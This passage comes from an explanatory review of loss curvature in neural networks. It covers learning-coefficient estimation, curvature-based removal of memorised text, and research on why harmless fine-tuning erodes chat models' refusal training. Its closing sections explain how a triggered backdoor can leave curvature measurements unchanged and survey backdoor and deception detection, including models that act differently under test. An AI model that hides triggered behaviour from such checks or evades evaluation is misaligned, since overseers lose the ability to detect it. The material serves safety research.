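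The rescaling that changes sharpness does not change the coefficient, because it multiplies small volumes by a constant and leaves the exponent the same. In the two-weight network, the coefficient is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). However, the coefficient does not measure steepness. It is the same for w² and 100w², so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a learning rate is stable.

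In singular learning theory, the coefficient is also related to generalisation: a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is approximately the coefficient divided by N, the number of training examples. For example, a coefficient of 1,000 with 100,000 examples would give an excess loss of 0.01. This result holds for predictions averaged over many possible weights when N is large. It does not directly guarantee anything about a single network found by gradient descent.

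### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample weights around the solution. The sampler works like a noisy optimiser:

1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Take a small gradient step, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the starting point.
3. Repeat many times, recording the loss after each step.
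4. Subtract the starting loss from the average recorded loss and multiply by a constant T.

The sampler draws each point with probability density proportional to e^(−Tε), where ε is the point's excess loss, so a larger T favours lower losses more strongly. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^k, the average excess loss of the samples is k/T, and multiplying it by T recovers k. With T = 1,000, the average is 0.0005 for the loss w² and 0.00025 for w⁴, which gives the correct k values of ½ and ¼.

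The sampler's settings can distort the estimate. The pull towards the starting point stops the sampler from drifting into another valley, but a strong pull also keeps it from exploring the current one. For the loss w², adding a penalty of ½γw² changes the estimate from ½ to T/(2T + γ). When γ = 2T, the estimate is ¼, which is the correct value for w⁴, so an engineer who set the pull too high could mistake an ordinary minimum for a degenerate one.

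The step size also affects the estimate. Suppose each step subtracts sT/2 times the gradient and adds normally distributed noise with variance s. With no pull, the estimate on w² is 1/(2 − sT), which is 0.53 when sT = 0.1 and 1 when sT = 1. The sampler diverges at sT = 2, for the same reason that gradient descent diverges when its learning rate is too high. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size, and with a step that small the sampler explores the flat directions slowly.

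The starting point can also cause errors. Many checkpoints from the middle of training are not minima, so the sampler may reach lower losses nearby. If the average sampled loss is 0.001 below the starting loss and T is 1,000, the estimate is −1, which is impossible for a volume.

Timaeus (2025), a research organisation that develops these methods, checked the estimator against cases where theory gives the exact value, then extended the method to models with billions of weights. Sampling takes more memory than training. Trying every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical, so the researchers used RMSProp's adaptive step sizes to make the results less sensitive to the settings. A few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even on large models, but these could still be inaccurate, since several short runs could all miss the same flat directions. If each sample needs one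 gradient, 300 samples take about as much computation as 150 Hessian-vector products.

### Stages in a transformer's training

*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues) uses the coefficient to divide the training of a small transformer language model into stages, and links these stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. Timaeus describes five stages and connects them to patterns in the text, such as common pairs of adjacent tokens and sequences that repeat earlier ones. Some of the boundaries between stages are not visible in the loss curve, so ordinary monitoring would miss them.

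Later work measured the coefficient for individual attention heads. During training, some heads specialised in repeated sequences or matching brackets, and some in code or ordinary prose. Timaeus also found stages in the training of small transformers that learn to sort lists.

More direct evidence on generalisation comes from a linear regression experiment in which transformers had to infer a rule from examples in their input. Transformers trained on few different rules memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The coefficient of the memorising solution rose with the number of rules. Timaeus explains the switch as a trade-off in which a more complex solution with a lower training loss eventually replaces a simpler one. If so, the solution with the lower coefficient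 generalised better, but the transformers did not keep it as training continued.

Timaeus reports no comparison between the coefficient and Hessian eigenvalues at the same checkpoints. The results therefore show that the coefficient can reveal stages that are not visible in the loss, but not whether sharpness, the trace or the spectral density would have revealed them too.

There is a simple way to test this. If the loss around a checkpoint is quadratic with no negative curvature, the sampler's estimate depends only on the Hessian's eigenvalues cᵢ:

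estimate = ½ Σ Tcᵢ / (Tcᵢ + γ).

With T = 1,000 and γ = 100, an eigenvalue of 100 contributes 0.4995 to the estimate, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.45, and an eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes 0.005. The estimate is then roughly half the number of eigenvalues well above γ/T, and stochastic Lanczos quadrature could also provide that half-count. A researcher could compute the estimate and the half-count on each side of a stage boundary. If they changed by the same amount, the Hessian would already contain the signal. Any difference between the two changes would come from features of the loss that second derivatives cannot describe.

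## What does curvature reveal about a model's knowledge and safety behaviour?

Curvature can show which directions in its weights a model uses for many kinds of text, and roughly how much a given change to the weights would disturb a known behaviour. It cannot reveal a behaviour that never appears in the measurement data. Researchers have made the most progress on memorised text, using curvature to decide which parts of the weights to remove.

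### Sharp for one example, flat on average

If a model has memorised a passage word for word, a small change to the weights that store it can stop the model from reciting it correctly, so the loss on that passage alone curves steeply. But few other passages use those weights, so the loss averaged over a large data set hardly changes. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this difference to separate memorised text from more general skills in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

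Suppose 1,000 examples all depend on one shared direction with curvature 1, and one memorised example also depends on a private direction with curvature 100. On that example alone, the private direction is 100 times sharper than the shared one. Its average curvature over all the examples is 0.1, which makes it ten times flatter than the shared one. Averaging can only dilute such private directions, because the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, although Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel. If ten of the 1,000 examples were copies of the memorised passage, the private direction would have an average curvature of 1 and look like a shared skill.

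The claim that memorised examples individually have high loss curvature comes from earlier studies. Two of them, by Isha Garg, Deepak Ravikumar and co-authors, measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. This difference can matter, although Merullo and colleagues consider it unimportant for their argument. Confident predictions flatten cross-entropy, so a perfectly memorised passage could have low curvature in the weights even when measured alone.

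Input curvature has its own limits as a sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The models began to memorise when input curvature on validation images separated from input curvature on training images. However, the curvature at a single image did not reflect how often the model copied that image.

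### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, edit the weight matrices in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They use K-FAC's two small matrices for each layer, A from its inputs and B from the gradients at its outputs. The edit has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and build A and B for each matrix, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions.
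2. Find the eigenvectors of A and B. Each pair, one from A and one from B, defines a component the same size as the weight matrix. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Write the weight matrix as a weighted sum of these components.
4. Rank the components by curvature, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
5. Set the weights of all the other components to zero, and add up what remains.

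For example, if A has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures 27, 9, 3 and 1, which add up to 40. With a 60% threshold (24 of the 40), the edit keeps only the first component, and with a 75% threshold (30 of the 40), it keeps the first two.

The vision test used image classifiers with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. A model can fit random labels only by memorising them. The edit, applied to the first and last layers with a 75% threshold, had these effects:

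| | Before | After the curvature edit | After the SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorised wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The SVD edit, a control that needs no data, uses the singular value decomposition to split a weight matrix into components ranked by size, then removes the smallest. The curvature edit did better but undid only part of the damage from the random labels. The same kind of network trained without them reached 77.2%.

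For language, Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model with a 60% threshold. They then gave the model the openings of passages it had memorised and counted how often it continued them exactly. One set of passages came from the training data and the other consisted of historical quotations. They also compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from examples of text to forget:

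| Method | Recites training passages | Recites quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit suppressed quotations that had not been marked for removal much better than BalancedSubnet did. But the SVD edit, which doesn't measure curvature, did almost as well, so these results give little reason to credit curvature itself. The evidence for curvature is better in the 1-billion-weight model, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest components may happen to line up with its high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly.

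Both edits had drawbacks. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is an increase of 0.18 in average loss per token. Choosing which layers to edit also required some known memorised passages, although the edit itself doesn't use them.

### What the edited model could still do

After the edit, the 7-billion-weight model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
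|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic errors seem to explain much of the edited model's drop in mathematics accuracy. On one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but hardly changed in computer science. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives but barely changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

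Merullo and colleagues also give an example of improved logical reasoning, but it is unconvincing. The edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, then makes a mistake about the order of operations that happens to lead to the right answer. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the edit spares logical reasoning.

Low curvature identifies directions that the sampled text seldom uses, which can include those the model uses to add numbers precisely as well as those involved in memorisation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the edit as sometimes heavy-handed. The ranking also depends on the sample. If the 20 million tokens were mostly arithmetic, the directions used for arithmetic would have higher average curvature, and the edit would be more likely to keep them. The edit also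 doesn't show that the memories are gone, since further training may bring them back.

### Why harmless fine-tuning might weaken safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it start answering them. This is surprising because refusal seems to depend on a small part of the weights, and an unrelated update should usually miss that part. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

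Their argument starts with a measure of the damage. They define the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-likelihood of ideal responses to a set of prompts. For a small change d to the weights, it is about

½dᵀFd,

where F is the Fisher matrix measured on those prompts. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same formula to define a region of safe updates. To keep the loss of safety below 0.01, the weights can move only 0.014 along a direction with curvature 100, but they can move 1.4 along one with curvature 0.01.

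The formula also shows why random updates should be harmless. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero. For a move of distance 1, the formula gives 50 along any of the ten sharp directions, but an average of 0.0000005 in a random direction, which is half the average eigenvalue.

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning updates are not random and can curve towards the sensitive directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. They set three conditions:

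1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has a few large eigenvalues, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient g has almost no component along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the first steps look safe.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg does have a component along them. Its length, after weighting by the square root of F, is at least γ.

They treat training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps and let t be the training time, which corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The change in the weights is then

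d = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms.

The first term barely moves the weights along the sensitive directions, but the second moves them a distance proportional to t². The damage to safety depends on the square of that distance and is roughly γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. If the gradient pointed along the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would grow as t², and doubling the time would only multiply it by four.

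An example with two weights, x and s, is enough to show the effect. Both weights start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is xs − x, and the loss of safety is 4s². At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only x. But the slope of the fine-tuning loss along s equals x, so s starts to move as x grows. After time t, s is about −t²/2 and the loss of safety is about t⁴.

### Do the conditions guarantee the fourth-power law?

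The proof of the law has a gap because it assumes that the quadratic formula for the loss of safety is accurate up to an error that grows as t³. For small t, that error could be larger than the predicted effect, which grows as t⁴.

A different safety loss shows that this matters. Replace 4s² with 4(s + ½x²)² and leave the fine-tuning loss unchanged. At the starting point, both safety losses are zero, both have zero gradient, and both have curvature 8 along s and 0 along x. All three conditions hold in both cases, and the weights follow the same path, but the damage is very different:

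| Time t | Damage with 4s² | Damage with 4(s + ½x²)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000006 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.00004 |

The second loss has a valley with a curved floor that the fine-tuning path nearly follows, and the damage grows as t⁸. The three conditions therefore do not guarantee fourth-power growth. The fourth-power law applies when the safety loss stays close to quadratic along the whole path.

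*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that pre-training creates a wide basin in the loss landscape, and that fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for particular capabilities, including safety. Models perform almost identically inside a basin and lose the capability outside it. If the basin floor is that flat, curvature measured in the middle would not show how far away the edge is, which is another reason to interpret curvature cautiously.

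The argument also assumes that the model's responses to safety prompts already match the ideal ones exactly. The gradient of the safety loss is then zero, so no small update can improve safety and the damage starts with the quadratic term. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker condition in an appendix, but it still requires a zero gradient, because otherwise some small update would improve safety and break their lower bound. Real models don't always have a zero gradient. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with a released Llama model that complied with 6.2% of harmful requests. Training on 256 safety examples reduced this to 0%, so the released model was not at an optimum for refusal.

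### What the experiments tested

In the first of two experiments, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses to sensitive prompts, then compressed them with random projections. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell off steeply, as the first condition requires. But if each response contributes one gradient, 100 responses on any subject can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The experiment included no comparison with ordinary text, so it cannot show that safety is unusually concentrated.

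In the second, they fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights on seven data sets. They gave each fine-tuned model an overlap score, dᵀFd, where d is the actual change in its weights. Another language model rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. When they trained all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the harmful data sets from the benign ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because training on them damages safety.

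The score was less informative in other ways:

- It did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA, a common method that trains only a small low-rank change to each weight matrix.
- It sorted data sets into categories better than it measured harm. After training all the weights of the smaller model on 100 school arithmetic problems, which count as benign, its harmfulness was 3.42. After bad medical advice, it was 3.86.
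- Computing it requires the change in the weights, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first. By then, the developer could also test its refusals directly.

Nor did fine-tuning always weaken safety. The larger model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on arithmetic or on dialogue summaries.

Neither experiment measured the curvature coupling or the growth rate. Springer and colleagues call the second-order calculation this requires computationally prohibitive, but computing the coupling takes only one Hessian-vector product, Hg, which can be approximated with two ordinary gradients. A researcher could then project the result onto the top eigenvectors of F. To test the growth rate, the researcher could save the model at several early steps and check whether each doubling of the training time multiplies the loss of safety by about 16.

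### Measuring curvature on refusals

Guo and colleagues measured the empirical Fisher in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions paired with correct answers. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block of weights, the top one made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions.

The control makes this a better test of concentration, but the wording of the answers could explain part of the difference. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so their gradients should point in similar directions, while answers to science questions vary. Harmless prompts that all had the same short reply would be a fairer comparison.

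Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary instructions, and the top eigenvalue in one of the last layer's feed-forward matrices rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 59.6%.

These numbers are for the empirical Fisher, which shrinks faster than the true Fisher as a model assigns higher probability to its labels. If safety training raised the probability of refusal from 90% to 99%, the output part of the empirical Fisher would fall by a factor of 100, but the output part of the true Fisher would fall by a factor of only about nine. The model learning to refuse could therefore explain much of the flattening, and its partly ceasing to refuse could explain some of the later rise. The location of the rise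 is more informative, because the eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling.

This result is also in tension with Springer and colleagues' theory that safety is fragile because it lies in sharp directions of the aligned model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made those directions much flatter and that sharpness returned during fine-tuning.

To find out where the behaviour changes, Guo and colleagues copied activations, the numbers that pass between layers, from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about location. The model chooses the next token almost directly from the final layer's output, so copying that output would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

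Their recovery tests are more convincing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on just ten safety examples returned the compliance rate to 0%. The model had evidently kept most of what it needed to refuse.

A direct test of sharpness gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their most heavily safety-trained models with ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that allows for the size of the weights. After 100 harmless examples, ASAM reduced compliance with harmful requests from 59.6% to 42.1% in the Llama model and from 67.5% to 24.5% in a Qwen model. LoRA, which does not target sharpness, reduced compliance further, to 11.0% and 2.5%. Both methods were less protective after 5,000 examples.

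Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* by studying the loss on harmful text. They measured this loss over a 20 × 20 grid of small weight changes, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the curvature of the two loss surfaces. The curvature patterns differed by 1.46% for harmful text and by 20.37% for general instructions. Bach and colleagues infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

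The same result also has a less reassuring interpretation. If fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals while the curvature on harmful text stayed almost the same, the curvature measurement did not detect the weaker refusals.

Bach and colleagues also use curvature to repair models. They compute the update that would raise the loss on harmful text and divide it by the curvature of the loss on the model's ordinary task. If the harmful-text gradient is (1, 1) and the task loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the update is (0.01, 1), which mostly changes the weight that affects the task less. They report that this reduced harmful responses while maintaining or improving performance on useful tasks.

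### When later training undoes fine-tuning

Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so it matters whether later training can reverse it. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tested this in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers resumed training on pre-training data and split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

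change ≈ −η g_Fᵀg_P + ½η² g_PᵀH_F g_P.

Here g_F and H_F are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, g_P is the gradient of the pre-training loss, and the formula assumes plain gradient descent. The first term measures whether the two gradients agree. The second term is the curvature of one loss along the update from another loss, which relative critical sharpness also measures. If the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of its loss, g_F is zero, so the gradients do not conflict and curvature causes all of the forgetting.

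As the researchers increased the share of fine-tuning data in the original mix, the curvature part became more important and the sharpness along the later update rose steadily. This helps explain why mixing in pre-training data makes fine-tuning last longer, but the model was about a hundredth of the size of those Guo and colleagues used. The experiment also tested narrow fine-tuning in general, so it does not show that refusals disappear in the same way.

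*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes an earlier cause, in which large changes early in a model's training set a persistent direction and later training pulls the model back along it. Both accounts could be true, since that direction might also have high curvature.

Using either account to forecast forgetting would be difficult. Watts and colleagues point out that developers may not know during training which direction later fine-tuning will take. Accurate local predictions may not be enough either. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) built a model that accurately predicted how small weight changes during fine-tuning would affect protected facts, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data.

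### Curvature belongs to a loss and a data set

Every measurement in this section depended on which text the researchers chose. A model can therefore behave badly on inputs outside that text without changing the curvature at all. Consider a model with two weights, w and c, that responds differently when its input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase:

- on trigger inputs, f(x) = wx + c
- on all other inputs, f(x) = wx

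The developer wants the output wx everywhere, so the model is sound if c = 0 and has a hidden behaviour if c = 1. Set w = 2 and use the square loss. The ordinary data are the inputs 1 and 2 with targets 2 and 4, and the trigger data are the input 1 with target 2. The Hessian's first row and column belong to w, and the second to c:

| Measurement | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary data | 0 | 0 |
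| Hessian on ordinary data | rows (2.5, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (2.5, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Loss on trigger data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hessian on trigger data | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |

The weight c never affects the output on ordinary data, so the loss and the Hessian are the same for every value of c. So are the sharpness, the trace, the spectral density and the local learning coefficient. The zero eigenvalue along c does not help either, because most eigenvalues of a real network are close to zero.

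On trigger data, only the loss distinguishes the sound model from the faulty one. The Hessian there shows that c affects the output, but it is the same for both models because the output is linear in the weights. Anyone who had the trigger could see the difference just by running the model.

Even on the right prompts, the output part of the Fisher matrix does not distinguish refusal from compliance. With two possible responses, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing, so it is 0.09 both for a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and for one that complies with 90% of them. Curvature can show how easily a behaviour would change, but a person still has to examine the behaviour to judge whether it is good.

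Real networks use many of the same weights for trigger inputs and ordinary ones, so a hidden behaviour might leave traces in the curvature on ordinary text. The two-weight model proves only that a hidden behaviour can exist without leaving such traces. Finding them would probably require a set of models known to be clean, as the alarm for wrong labels did.

### Has anyone used curvature to find hidden behaviour?

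No published study appears to have used the curvature of a language model's loss to detect deception or a hidden goal. The closest work looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker has trained a model to show in response to a trigger.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) examines models that connect images and text. The method searches for an input feature that makes a model behave as if it had a backdoor. Clean models also have such features, so the search alone can't identify the backdoored ones. The researchers compared the models' loss surfaces on a two-dimensional grid, computing a 2 × 2 Hessian at each point and counting the positive eigenvalues. Backdoored models had smooth, symmetrical basins with more positive curvature, while clean models had irregular ones. The method uses curvature to expose hidden behaviour, but the researchers had to build a loss around the kind of backdoor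 they suspected.

Other work on backdoors also depends on prior knowledge. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses Hessian-vector products to study a defence for models merged from several others, but it measures curvature on an adversarial data set, so the relevant inputs must already be available. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) proposes watching for training batches with an unusually low Fisher trace, which might indicate poisoned examples, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

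*Curved Inference II* (2026) looks for signs of deceptive reasoning in the geometry of a model's internal processing as it answers, not in the curvature of a loss, despite the similar name. Its evidence is modest. For some measurement strategies, a more precise method changed the result from p = 0.555 to p = 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Several safety questions require methods other than measuring curvature. Behavioural tests are needed to check whether a model refuses kinds of request it has not seen, and whether it acts differently when it appears to recognise a test. These tests work only if the testers think of the right situation. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, may help find what the testers did not think of, such as an unknown trigger or the goal behind an answer.

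*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for hidden behaviours without using curvature. It fine-tunes to match activations, then ranks groups of prompts by the difference that remains. In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference for the group containing the trigger was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary groups. However, the researchers had supplied that group themselves, so the method could miss a trigger unlike any of the prompts tested.
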